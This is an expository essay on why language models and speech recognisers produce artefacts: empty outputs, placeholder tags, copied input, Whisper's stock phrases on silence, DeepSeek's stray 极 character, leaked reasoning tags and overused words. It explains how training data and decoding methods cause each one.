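Yoshida concedes that a model makes an error if it gives the empty output any probability when the data contain no empty targets. But Yoshida considers the error understandable, because filtering out empty targets leaves the truncated ones in place. In Europarl, a German line meaning "And the lyrics go on:" has the English translation "And", and the heading about aid to Iran has "(1)". A model trained on translations that break off after one word may reasonably give some probability to a translation that ends before the first word.

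Yoshida asks who would stake $1,000 to win $1 on a test set containing no empty outputs. Few people would, so their own estimate of the probability of an empty output isn't zero either. The bet covers a whole test set, though, so it implies a much lower probability for each sentence. In a set of 2,000 sentences, a one in 1,000 chance of at least one empty output works out at about one in two million per sentence. The models Shi and colleagues trained with one end token and smoothing gave the empty output more than a hundred times that probability. But even one in two million would make the empty output more probable than any good translation of a sentence with 21 two-way choices.

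The experiments with restricted lengths fit Yoshida's explanation fairly well. Shi and colleagues designed them to make the target length more predictable, but the restriction would also have removed many truncated targets, such as one-word translations of long sentences. Under the restriction, empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 1.0% with the single end token still in use. This suggests that a shared end token is most harmful when the data contain sentences that end in odd places. Separating the effect of truncation from that of unpredictable length would require removing only the truncated targets and keeping the other variation in length.

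Separate end tokens are consistent with both explanations, since they also stop the model from applying what it learned about one-word targets to empty ones. They don't prevent truncated outputs in general, because outputs with separate tokens were still only 74% as long as the human translations from German and 86% as long from English. Similarly, Alpaca's mode for a request to name popular alternative bands is "1. Nirvana", a list that stops after the first item.

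None of this is needed to explain the "nooutput" tag. Alpaca's targets included it, so a model that gave it no probability would have been wrong.

For story completion, Yoshida and colleagues do attribute the problem to the model. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on five-sentence stories and had it write the fifth sentence from the first four. The empty output had an average probability of four or five in 10,000, several times higher than in the translation model, although the stories are much cleaner than translation data. They suspect that fine-tuning had not fully overwritten what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end.

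Answers compete for probability here as they do in the other models. In a story about Sarah, who has a new telescope, the empty output has a probability of one in 2,400, slightly higher than the one in 2,900 for "Sarah never looked back.", the most probable ending listed. The empty output's probability likely came from the base model. If so, cleaning the stories further would not have changed the result.

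## When the most probable string is actually produced

Yoshida and colleagues found the tag by searching for Alpaca's modes, which an ordinary user never does. The same probabilities can make the tag almost certain to appear or practically impossible, depending on the decoding procedure.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has 100,000 good answers with a probability of 0.00001 each, and the tag has a probability of 0.0006. (These figures are rounded, so they add up to slightly more than one.) The tag is 60 times as probable as any single good answer, so it is the mode. But sampling produces it only about 6 times in 10,000 answers, because the good answers together have nearly all the probability.

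Some procedures work on one token at a time, so the example also needs tokens. Suppose every good answer has five words, each with ten equally likely options. This gives 10⁵ answers with a probability of 0.1⁵ each, as required. The tag's first token has a probability of 0.0006, and the rest follows with near certainty.

| Procedure | How often it returns the tag |
|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 6 in 10,000 |
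| Sampling at temperature 1/2 | 3.6 in a million |
| Sampling at temperature 1/3 | 1 in 46 million |
| Greedy decoding | Never |
| Squaring the probabilities of whole answers, then sampling | 3.5% |
| Cubing them, then sampling | 68% |
| Keeping the most probable of 100 samples | 5.8% |
| Keeping the most probable of 1,000 samples | 45% |
| Exact search | Always |

Greedy decoding takes one of the ten first words, each with a probability of 0.1, so it misses the tag. It would produce the tag only if the tag's first token were the most probable one. That would happen if the good answers opened with 10,000 different words at 0.0001 each, but most real answers have far fewer likely openings, and many begin with "The" or with words from the question.

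Squaring the probability of every complete answer turns the tag's advantage over each good answer from 60 to 1 into 3,600 to 1. There are 100,000 good answers on the other side, so after rescaling the tag has a share of 3,600/103,600, or about 3.5%. Cubing raises the advantage to 216,000 to 1, which is more than the number of good answers, and the tag takes over. In general, if an artefact is r times as probable as each of N equally likely good answers, raising all the probabilities to the power k gives it a share of

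rᵏ/(rᵏ + N)

With the fourth power, the tag's share in the example is already above 99%.

A temperature of 1/2 also squares probabilities, but it does so one token at a time and rescales at every position. At the first position, before rescaling, the tag's token drops to 0.0006², or 0.00000036, while the ten good words add up to 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. After rescaling, the tag is about 170 times rarer than at temperature 1. It competes only with the ten first words, each far more probable than its own first token. Once the program has drawn one of those words, it can no longer produce the tag, so the four remaining choices of wording don't reduce the good answers' chances relative to the tag. When the program squares whole answers, all five choices reduce each good answer's chances relative to the tag.

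Lowering the temperature can make an artefact more common instead of suppressing it. If the good answers opened with 10,000 equally likely words, a temperature of 1/2 would raise the tag's frequency from 0.06% to 0.36%. The effect depends on how probable the artefact's first token is relative to the other first tokens, which can't be inferred from the artefact's rank among complete answers.

### Which procedures favour the mode

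Chat assistants usually sample token by token, often with a temperature of one or less and a cutoff that removes improbable tokens. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling allows only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Yoshida and colleagues see these methods as remedies for noise that harms sampling, such as scattered spelling mistakes. In the example, both methods also remove the tag, because its first token is always excluded at k = 10 or p = 0.95.

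Power sampling, which is mostly a research technique, samples from sharpened whole-answer probabilities. It does this approximately, by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft and using the probability of the whole text to decide which version to keep.

Drawing many samples and keeping the most probable one is simpler and has a similar effect. In the example, the tag is chosen whenever it is among the samples, so the probability of outputting it with n samples is 1 − (1 − 0.0006)ⁿ, which is 99.8% for 10,000 samples. A developer who draws more samples to find the "best" answer will therefore see the tag more often.

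Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, drew up to 10,000 samples per sentence from an English–French translation model, kept the most probable one and scored it with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. As the number of samples grew, the chosen translations became more probable, but their BLEU scores eventually fell. Shorter outputs explain little of this drop, because BLEU's penalty factor for brevity only moved from 0.975 to 0.966 between 300 and 10,000 samples.

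Beam search falls between greedy decoding and exact search. In the worked example, a beam must keep more than 1,000 partial answers to find the tag. After three tokens, 1,000 good beginnings have a probability of 0.001 each, so all of them are more probable than the tag, at 0.0006. One token later, the good beginnings have a probability of only 0.0001 each, and the tag is more probable than any of them. An empty output is easier to find because it is complete at the first position, where only ten tokens are more probable.

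Many beam search programs divide an answer's log-probability by its length, so that short answers don't score higher just because they have fewer factors. This counteracts empty outputs, but Yoshida and colleagues point out that it doesn't affect other distractors. They imagine a translation model that repeats its input with a probability of one in a billion. Dividing by length doesn't favour a good translation over the repetition, because the two are about equally long. If the input is long enough, the repetition is still more probable than any good translation.

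### Copied sentences in machine translation

Translation models often repeated their input instead of translating it in the 2010s, when beam search was the standard way to run them. Ott and colleagues found that in two widely used datasets, English–French and English–German, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs had a target that was mostly a copy of the source. They counted a target as a copy if the source and target shared at least half of their combined vocabulary, excluding punctuation and numbers. These pairs enter the data when developers add text collected automatically from the web to cleaner translations.

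A copy is a low-entropy distractor, like a repeated question. Copies made up 2.6% of the English–French model's outputs with greedy decoding, 2.9% with a beam of 5, 3.2% with a beam of 10 and 3.5% with a beam of 20.

To measure the damage, Ott and colleagues trained English–German models on about 270,000 sentence pairs from news commentary in which no target copied its source. They then replaced a random share of the targets with their sources and trained again. When 1% of the targets were copies, the score at beam size 20 was 3.3 BLEU points lower than with none. At 10%, every decoding method except greedy lost more than half its score.

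The probabilities of individual tokens explain why copying affected wide beams most. The English–French model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, close to the rate of copies in its training data. After about three copied words, the model was almost certain to continue copying. A narrow beam therefore drops the copy at the start, while a wide beam may keep it until the good translations become less probable than the copy.

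In a hypothetical example, a copy that starts with a probability of 0.01 and then continues with certainty stays at 0.01. A translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 is much more probable at first, but it drops below 0.01 at the thirteenth token and ends at 0.0008 after twenty. The copy therefore overtakes the translation if the search keeps it as a candidate until the thirteenth token.

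Ott and colleagues noted that even a perfect model of such data might return copies. Yoshida and colleagues' later argument about distractors depends on this possibility.

In samples from the noisy models, exact copies were less frequent than in the training data when copies were rare there, and more frequent when they were common. The models also produced partial copies, which did not appear in the training data. The combined rate of exact and partial copies matched the rate of copies in the data.

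A model can learn how much bad text its training data contains without reproducing the frequency of each particular bad string. It can spread the probability of bad text over several variants, which makes each variant less likely to be the most probable string. A short tag has less room to vary than a copied sentence.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can choose among samples without favouring the artefact. It draws a set of samples and picks the one most similar to the rest, whatever its probability. A tag that appears once among 100 good answers is not chosen, because it resembles none of them. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports a test with copies in the training data. When copies made up about 10% of the data, around half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with less than 10% of the MBR outputs. For Arabic–German,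 MBR scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search when copies made up between 5% and 25% of the data. The test is artificial, since copies are easy to filter out of real data, but both methods were compared on the same training data, so the difference in copying comes from the decoding method.

### Inputs that say little

An artefact can also reach users without any search for probable answers, if the input contains almost no information about what the answer should be. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer y given an input x is

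P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y) / P(x)

Here P(y) is how common the answer y is overall, and P(x | y) is how well the input x fits that answer. P(x) is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If the input fits all answers equally well, P(x | y) doesn't affect the ranking either, and the most common answer in the data ranks first.

Suppose one in 1,000 transcripts in a speech dataset reads "Thanks for watching", and one in a billion is a particular sentence about tomorrow's weather. A clear recording of the weather sentence matches that sentence far more than a million times better than it matches "Thanks for watching", so the weather sentence is the more probable transcript. Static matches both equally badly, so "Thanks for watching" remains a million times more probable.

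Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, behaves much like this. It generates a transcript from audio token by token, as a language model generates text. When the audio contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, unlike in translation, where an empty output was usually an error. Whisper often produces stock phrases instead of an empty transcript.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3, an automatic speech recognition (ASR) model, on 301,317 audio files without speech. Most of the files came from four public sound collections, from which they removed everything tagged as speech, human voices, singing or music. They added 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise. They set the language to English and used greedy decoding at temperature zero, so the results did not depend on random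 sampling.

Whisper produced text for 121,378 of the files, or 40.3%. There were 41,231 different outputs, but the 1,270 that occurred more than once accounted for 67% of the cases. These are some of the most frequent outputs, in the simplified spelling that Barański and colleagues used for counting:

| Output | Share of the cases with text | Approximate number of files |
|---|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% | 30,100 |
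| thanks for watching | 10.32% | 12,500 |
| so | 3.80% | 4,600 |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% | 3,100 |
| i m not sure what i m doing here | 0.54% | 660 |
| meow | 0.48% | 580 |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.46% | 560 |

Barański and colleagues attribute the phrases largely to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. The credit to Amara, a subtitling platform, is the clearest artefact of the seven. Subtitlers add such credits to the text, but nobody speaks them, so the credit was a wrong transcript even in training. "Thanks for watching" is harder to classify because many people say it at the end of a video. It could have been accurate in training and become an error only when Whisper produces it for a recording of traffic.

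One experiment suggests that the particular sound often matters little. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 of the files to fixed lengths. When a changed file still led to text, the text matched the original file's in only 18% to 31% of cases. The sound does have some influence, though, since animal noises often led to words like "bark" and "woof".

Silence is a further test because it contains less information than any other recording. Barański and colleagues added either silence or other sounds to 80 short speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They then checked the new transcripts for repeated fragments and for phrases from a list of outputs that were common in the first experiment but unusual in ordinary English. These faults appeared in 17.1% of the recordings with silence and 21.1% of those with other sounds. Among the faulty transcripts, 67.5% of those with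 silence contained a listed phrase, compared with 21.6% of those with other sounds. Listed phrases therefore appeared in about 12% of all the recordings with silence and 5% of those with other sounds.

Low information can't be the whole explanation. In the length experiment, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of the 200 files when they were cut to one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. A thirty-second recording contains more sound than a ten-second one, so something else must cause the rise between those lengths. Barański and colleagues suspect the extra rules that Whisper applies to recordings longer than its thirty-second window.

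The stock phrases have a second possible explanation. Subtitle credits probably appear most often where nobody is speaking, such as over the closing seconds of a video. If so, Whisper has learned a real connection between silence and credits instead of falling back on text that is common overall. The results for silence fit both explanations. Separating them would require checking what sound accompanied the credits in Whisper's training data.

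The decoding method matters for Whisper as it did for the translation models. With greedy decoding, 19.5% of the recordings with added sounds had detectable faults in their transcripts, and a quarter of the faulty transcripts contained a stock phrase from the list. With a beam of 5, 28.2% had detectable faults, and just over half of the faulty transcripts contained a stock phrase. The share of all these recordings with a stock phrase therefore tripled, from about 5% to 15%. These figures are for sounds added before or after the speech. The increase was larger when the sounds also overlapped the speech.

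In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear rule could detect invented transcripts from the numbers Whisper computes from the audio before it writes any text. Adjusting these numbers during use cut the share of non-speech recordings with invented text from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3. The starting rate is about twice the one Barański and colleagues found, so it depends heavily on which sounds are tested. Still, the improvement suggests that the numbers contained useful evidence from the audio even when Whisper wrote the phrase.

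Few users will ever transcribe a file of pure static, but ordinary recordings also have quiet stretches, such as when a speaker stops to think. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, in which about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained material that was not in the audio. Roughly 38% of those cases included potentially harmful or misleading statements. Invented material was more common in transcriptions of recordings with long pauses.

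### Language models without a question

A text model receives the least information when it has no prompt. In August 2025, the researcher Jack Morris generated about ten million texts without a prompt from gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. More than 5,000 of them posed and tried to solve the same programming problem about dominoes.

That is about one text in 2,000, close to the rate of the tag in Alpaca's data. Anyone who had drawn only 100 samples would probably have missed it, but it is still far too many for a coincidence, given how many programming problems are possible. The problem, or something close to it, may have come up often in the model's training, though the count can't show in what form. The domino puzzle looks strange only because nobody asked for it. It is perfectly good training material, so the count doesn't make it an artefact.

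Users of DeepSeek, a Chinese company's chatbot, described a related effect in May 2026. When they sent only the "think" marker, which normally opens the model's reasoning, they received answers to questions they had not asked. A model can produce such answers without access to any other conversation, although a user could easily suspect that they came from someone else's. If reasoning about some question always followed the marker in training, the model is likely to continue from the marker alone by reasoning about a plausible question.

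An invented question of this kind differs from the "nooutput" tag because it doesn't require a single bad string to be common in the training data. The DeepSeek answers concerned various subjects, so removing one string from the data would not prevent them. The problem lies in the input, and a program could refuse to send a message that contains only a marker. But with the domino problem, the same content returned thousands of times, which gives a developer something specific to look for in the training data.

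### The tag as a crude refusal

If a user asks Alpaca to render a 3D model of a house and gets the "nooutput" tag, the response isn't obviously a mistake. Alpaca can't render a 3D model, and the tag at least doesn't imply that it can. Text-davinci-003 had used the tag for the same request in the training data. A model that has learned to connect the tag with such requests has correctly linked it to requests that the model can't fulfil.

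Yoshida's figures give this reading some support. Alpaca had probably learned which prompts the tag tends to follow, as the tag's low probability on the C++ question suggested. If, for illustration, 1% of Alpaca's 52,000 training tasks were impossible for a text model and all 28 tags were in answers to those tasks, the rate among them would be 28 in 520, or 5.4%. When sampling from Alpaca, the tag would then appear in about one in every 19 responses to impossible requests, often enough for users to notice.

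On the other hand, the tag is a poor way to refuse. A user can't tell whether it means the task is impossible, the program has crashed or the right answer is blank. It offers no alternative, such as a written description of the house. Alpaca's training data also didn't teach refusal consistently, as the logo and Waterloo examples show.

The disagreement largely disappears if we judge the decision to decline separately from its wording. Declining the request is right, but the tag used to decline it is still an artefact of how the data was made, and a good answer would put the same message in a sentence. The tag would be the right output if the reader were a program that checks the answer field for it.

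Whisper's "meow" raises the same difficulty. Barański and colleagues count it as a hallucination because their recordings contain no speech, but it would be a correct subtitle for a recording of a cat.

That defence does not apply to the C++ question. Alpaca can explain what C++ is, so both the use of the tag and its wording would be wrong. The tag's probability there is only one in 35,000, so a user would need about 24,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it once. Ordinary sampling therefore probably produces the tag most often where it is most defensible. A procedure that looks for the most probable answer, however, can return the tag for the C++ question every time.

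A direct test would compare the tag's probability on pairs of similar requests, such as "Describe a house" and "Render a 3D model of a house". If the tag were hundreds of times more probable after the second request, it would be working as a badly worded refusal. If the two probabilities were about equal, the tag would be noise that Alpaca hadn't learned to associate with any kind of request. The result affects how a developer should repair the data. Deleting the tagged examples would remove a signal that some requests are impossible, while the model would still be trained on the description of the logo and the invented history of Waterloo. Replacing each tag with a plain sentence about what the model can't do would keep the signal.

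## Stray characters and placeholders inside answers

The "nooutput" tag replaces a whole answer. Other artefacts appear inside an otherwise fine answer, such as a Chinese character in a line of program code. A string of this kind only has to outrank the alternatives at one position, not outrank every complete answer.

### Winning a single position

The threshold for whole answers carries over if we count possible next tokens instead of possible answers. Suppose n good tokens could come next, all equally likely, and a stray token has a probability of ε at that position. The stray token is the most probable one when

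ε > 1/(n + 1)

If there are 50 good ways to begin a sentence, a stray token needs a probability of only 2% to outrank the alternatives there. In the middle of a word there may be only one good continuation, so the stray token needs a probability of more than one half. The variety of the remaining text doesn't help it, although that variety let a tag with a probability of one in 35,000 outrank every explanation of C++.

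The most probable next token may also not belong to the most probable whole answer. Suppose that at some point in a program a stray character has a probability of 0.5 and the correct fragment has 0.4. Greedy decoding takes the stray character, which breaks the code. If the model could then continue in ten equally likely ways, each of those answers has a probability of 0.05, counted from the stray character onwards. The correct fragment has only two likely continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.2. Exact search, which finds the most probable whole answer, would therefore return a clean program.

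Under sampling, a stray character can appear at any position in an answer, whereas a tag that replaces the answer can appear only at the first. If a stray character has a probability of one in 10,000 at every position, an answer of 2,000 tokens will contain it at least once about 18% of the time. Top-k and top-p sampling would remove nearly all of these cases, so a character that keeps appearing under those settings must be quite probable where it appears.

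### The character 极 in DeepSeek-V3.1

In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1, a model with public parameters. Users soon found that it inserted the Chinese character 极, which means "extreme", into code and English text. In one reported case "time.Second", the Go programming language's constant for one second, came out as "time.Se极". The character appeared even when users allowed only the most probable token at each step, so the model seems to have ranked it first there.

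According to IT Services Circle's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Keeps Spitting the ‘Extreme’ Token*, developers first saw the character on Volcano Engine and Chutes, two services that run models for other companies. Later reports involved Tencent's programming assistant CodeBuddy and DeepSeek's own interface.

A stray character that a reader would skip over in an English sentence could do serious damage in code, because a file path with an extra character points to the wrong place. In the forum thread *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that 极 often appeared in file paths when the model edited an existing file, even if the task was only to add a function. The user called Cursor unusable with this model.

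A low rate of contamination explains Alpaca's tag, but it can't explain "time.Se极" in the same way. After "time.Se" in a Go program there is essentially one sensible continuation, so 极 needed a probability of around one half or more. A model that matched the frequencies in its data would give 极 that probability only if about half of the similar passages contained it, which is hard to believe. Something must have made 极 far more probable in this context than its frequency in such passages would justify.

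### Where the character could have come from

The researcher Huang Zhewei suspects that the stray 极 comes from uncleaned training data. According to IT Services Circle, Huang had seen a similar pattern in R1-0528, an earlier DeepSeek model, which would repeat itself at length and then end its output with 极. Huang hypothesizes that text using 极长 ("extremely long") in connection with arrays stayed in the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or for the earlier general training. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could then have taught it to use 极 to stop.

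This hypothesis could work, because a learned rule such as "stop a runaway list with 极" could make the character very probable in some contexts while it stays rare overall. But it fits R1-0528 better than V3.1. In V3.1's "time.Se极", there is no long list to stop, and the character appears in the middle of a word. To explain that output, Huang would have to assume that the rule spread to contexts where it makes no sense. DeepSeek hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't check whether it contains the suspected text.

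In CodeBuddy, the fault even appeared as an advertisement containing 极, which gives some support to the idea of dirty data. Advertising is common junk in text collected from the web, and a model that has just written 极 may continue with a phrase that often followed that character in its training data. That would explain the advertisement, but not why the model wrote 极 in the first place.

Users also proposed an unlikely explanation, that the model confuses 极 with a token next to it in the vocabulary's numbering. The numbers are only labels, and the model stores a separate list of numerical values for each token, regardless of its neighbours. If a program read the labels one place off, all of the text would be garbled. IT Services Circle lists three forms of the stray token that mean the same thing but are far apart in the numbering: the English word "extreme" (15075), the simplified character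 极 (2577) and the traditional character 極 (16411).

Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar stored values, so an internal state that makes 极 likely will also make "extreme" and 極 somewhat more likely. Because these tokens share a meaning, the fault probably arises inside the model, before the program turns a token number into text. The shared meaning doesn't show whether bad data caused the fault.

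Another possible cause is quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters with less precision to save memory. In *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, alexchenyu described 极 appearing in English text from a quantised copy of R1-0528. It appeared intermittently when prompts were very long (for example, above 50,000 tokens) and contained code or formatted text. alexchenyu blamed quantisation or a mismatch between the model and its tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens and back, and guessed that the program was misreading a token such as "_St".

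A fixed tokenizer mismatch would turn the same token into 极 every time, but the fault is intermittent. alexchenyu had also made sure that the tokenizer files came from the same version, which didn't help. Rounding during quantisation is a more plausible cause, because small errors in the parameters can change which of two closely matched tokens ranks first. But 极 must already have been a close second for that to happen, so quantisation could make the character more frequent without being its source. If the reports from DeepSeek's own interface are right, copies quantised by other people can't be the whole explanation either.

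Huang and alexchenyu both saw the character in R1-0528 after long text, Huang after long repetitions and alexchenyu after long prompts. The Cursor report may fit this pattern, because programming assistants often add large parts of a project to the prompt. The character also appears in two successive models, so the later one may have learned it from the earlier one's outputs.

### What DeepSeek said about the fix

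On September 22, 2025, DeepSeek replaced V3.1 with V3.1-Terminus. The English announcement (DeepSeek, 2025) says "no more random chars". The company's other notes are more cautious. The model card refers to "reducing instances" of mixed Chinese and English text and of "occasional abnormal characters", and the Chinese note uses a verb that means "eased". All three describe the change as a response to user feedback, but none mentions 极 or says how often the problem occurred or why.

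The notes confirm that the complaints were about a real fault, and DeepSeek responded by publicly releasing new model weights. If the fault had been in its serving software, DeepSeek could have corrected the software and kept the model. The model card also names V3.1-Base as the base model of Terminus. If DeepSeek left that base model unchanged, the improvement came from later training, which makes fine-tuning or reinforcement learning a likelier source of the fault than the general pretraining text. This inference is weak because later training can also suppress a fault that the base model already had.

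DeepSeek switched its app, website and programming interface to Terminus at the same time, so an unannounced software change could have contributed to the improvement on those services. There is little independent evidence that Terminus fixed the bug. The Cursor user wrote that it does, but was still waiting for Cursor to offer it. DataFunTalk's *DeepSeek‑V3.1‑Terminus Fixes the ‘Extreme’ Bug and Outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro* also presents the bug as fixed, but it was reporting DeepSeek's own announcement.

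All three notes list the stray characters in the same item as mixed Chinese and English, under the heading of language consistency, but ordinary language mixing would look different. A model that slipped into Chinese while writing "Second" should produce 秒, the Chinese word for a second, not the word for "extreme".

Anyone with enough hardware could use the public parameters to narrow down the cause. They would run V3.1-Base, V3.1 and Terminus, at the precision DeepSeek intended, on the code up to and including "time.Se", and compare the probability that 极 comes next. A high probability in the base model would point to the general text, and a jump between the base model and V3.1 would point to the training in between.

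### The same symptom from a software fault

In the same month, users of Anthropic's Claude models saw very similar errors that had nothing to do with training data. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that on August 25 the company deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of a reply, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

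The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. Claude models on other companies' platforms did not have the problem. So the stray characters began with a deployment, stayed on the servers that had received it and disappeared without retraining. An artefact learned from data would have appeared on every platform that ran the model.

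By that standard 极 looks like a learned fault, since it appeared on several services and DeepSeek released a new model in response. The stray text also had the same meaning each time, while the Claude fault produced different scripts and broken code. The comparison isn't perfect, because companies that host the same public model often use the same open-source software and could share a bug in it.

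Another of Anthropic's findings weakens a natural argument about 极. In December 2024 the company discovered that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting that should always select it. Two parts of the calculation used different levels of precision and so ranked different tokens first. A later fault in the shortcut for finding the top tokens depended on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

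A user who allows only the top token can therefore receive the model's second choice or a lower-ranked one. To be sure that 极 ranked first after "time.Se", someone has to check the probabilities directly, preferably with two different programs. The variety of services makes such a mistake less likely for V3.1 but doesn't rule it out.

Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The company has since added checks for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These can catch a Thai word in an English reply whatever its cause, but they don't show whether the cause was a software fault or the training data.

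### Empty reasoning blocks

Many current models write out their reasoning between opening and closing "think" tags before they answer. These tags are in the training data by design, but they can still end up in the wrong place. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) traces one such case to the training targets.

One project fine-tuned models to reason in Cantonese. A quarter of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data had targets with an empty reasoning block, in which the closing tag directly followed the opening one. After SFT, the eight-billion-parameter model produced an empty block on six of eight test prompts.

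Six of the eight blocks were empty, but if each prompt had an independent 25% chance of an empty block, six or more would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The reason may be that the closing tag is always the same token, while real reasoning can start with many different words. Suppose that, after the opening tag, the closing tag has a probability of 25% and 15 possible first words have a probability of 5% each. Greedy decoding would select the closing tag every time because it is the most probable single token, and sampling at a temperature of 1/2 would select it 62.5% of the time.

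Whether this explains the result depends on the decoding settings and how varied the openings were. The model may also have learned that prompts like the test prompts usually go with an empty block. The project's larger 30-billion-parameter model wrote some reasoning on all eight prompts, so the data format alone doesn't determine the outcome.

A later stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, with a judge that took format into account, corrected the smaller model without any new reasoning data. The model could evidently still reason in Cantonese and only had to stop closing the block immediately, which is consistent with the idea of a single bad choice.

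### Markers that the product should have hidden

Users of DeepSeek-V3.1 had a different problem with the same tags. On the feedback site of Kagi, a search company, a user called mots reported that the reasoning appeared in full, followed by a closing tag and then the answer. Another user found that the reasoning wasn't hidden because the opening tag was missing. The thread *Deepseek v3.1 terminus bugs*, on the forum of the hosting company SambaNova, describes the same problem in Terminus.

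The most likely cause is a mismatch between the program that prepares the prompt and the one that displays the output. If the first program has already written the opening tag, the model correctly continues with its reasoning and writes only the closing tag. A display program that looks for both tags in the model's output then finds only one and doesn't hide the reasoning. One SambaNova user saw the fault after switching on reasoning mode through a prompt-format setting, which is consistent with this explanation. Changing the training data would be the wrong fix, because the model followed the format correctly.

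According to another comment on the Kagi site, V3.1 sometimes used tags with the word "thinking" instead of "think". A missing opening tag in the display wouldn't change the word in the tags, so the model probably wrote this variant itself. It may have learned it from text made for a different system, but the comment alone isn't enough to establish that.

The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* reports that since February 2025 ChatGPT has sometimes left codes such as "turn0search0" in its text when trying to add an external link. The code appears to refer to a particular search result, and the product would normally replace it with a working link. If so, the model has to write these codes for its citations to work, and readers see them only when the product fails to replace them or a user copies the text with the codes still in it. Deleting every such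 code from the training data could therefore leave the model unable to cite anything. However, the same code would be an artefact in another model's training data if it came from a web page where someone had pasted it.

### Fields that nobody filled in

Wikipedia editors have collected many examples of chatbot text with unfilled placeholders in a guide called "Signs of AI writing". One is a letter of complaint about an article on "[Entertainer's Name]". Another is an edit request that still contains a bracketed instruction to describe the section and give reasons. The guide also quotes a citation with "URL" in place of a web address and "2025-XX-XX" as the access date.

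A display fault is unlikely in these cases, since a chatbot has no hidden entertainer's name to insert. The brackets were most likely part of the answer, but some users may have asked for a template. The guide partly blames people who forget to fill in the blanks. Without the original prompts, nobody can tell which of these letters were faulty when the chatbot wrote them.

A chatbot that hasn't opened a page has no true access date to give, and the placeholder "2025-XX-XX" is at least easier to spot than an invented date. But the word "URL" in the same citation suggests that the model was following the pattern of a blank citation form. Such forms are normal text in a manual on how to cite. The placeholder would count as an artefact only if the training data contained supposedly finished citations with the fields still blank, and the guide offers no evidence about that.

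### How glitch tokens differ

alexchenyu called the stray 极 a "glitch token", but the term usually refers to something else. Willison, in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, defines glitch tokens as tokens or strings that trigger strange behaviour in a language model. The simplest test is to ask the model to repeat the string and nothing else. DeepSeek-V3 failed on the token " Nameeee", with a space in front, and variously took it for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

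The usual explanation is that the token appeared too rarely during training. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, often using a different collection of text, so it can contain strings that hardly occur in the training data. The values stored for such a token stay close to their random starting point, so the model has little basis for interpreting it.

Rarity also makes a glitch token hard to produce. At every position, training raises the score of the target token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. If a token is never a target, training only lowers its score. The "nooutput" tag, by contrast, got its probability from being a target in 28 training examples.

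The character 极 is not rare. Vocabularies of this type generally give low numbers to common strings, and 极 is number 2577 out of about 128,000. A model trained on a large amount of Chinese has seen it in many ordinary sentences and should easily repeat it on request. Glitch tokens and artefacts in the targets also need opposite repairs, because a model needs more examples of a glitch token to learn what it means, while more examples of an artefact would make it appear more often.

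## Habits of phrasing spread by rewards and reused outputs

A stray 极 in a file path is always an error, but "goblin" is an ordinary English word that an answer about folklore or a fantasy game may well need. When OpenAI's models began putting goblins into metaphors on all sorts of subjects, any one of those metaphors could seem like a one-off word choice, and the fault became visible only when people counted how often the word appeared.

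### Where an artefact ends and a habit begins

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A high count doesn't prove that a word is a tic, since a technical answer has to repeat its terms. The paper therefore proposes a second count of only the answers where a reader judges the expression unnecessary. For example, if a model mentioned frogs in 5% of its answers, nearly always in response to questions about frogs, and goblins in 1%, mostly where they were unnecessary, the goblins would be the tic.

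A single placeholder tag in a training target is enough to identify an artefact. With "goblin", the artefact is the overuse of the word. Some uses are in the data because the topic called for them and others because of how a developer trained an earlier model, and often nobody can tell which from a single sentence. A developer can delete every tag without loss, but deleting every example that contains "goblin" would also remove good answers about goblins.

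### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to have those words included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

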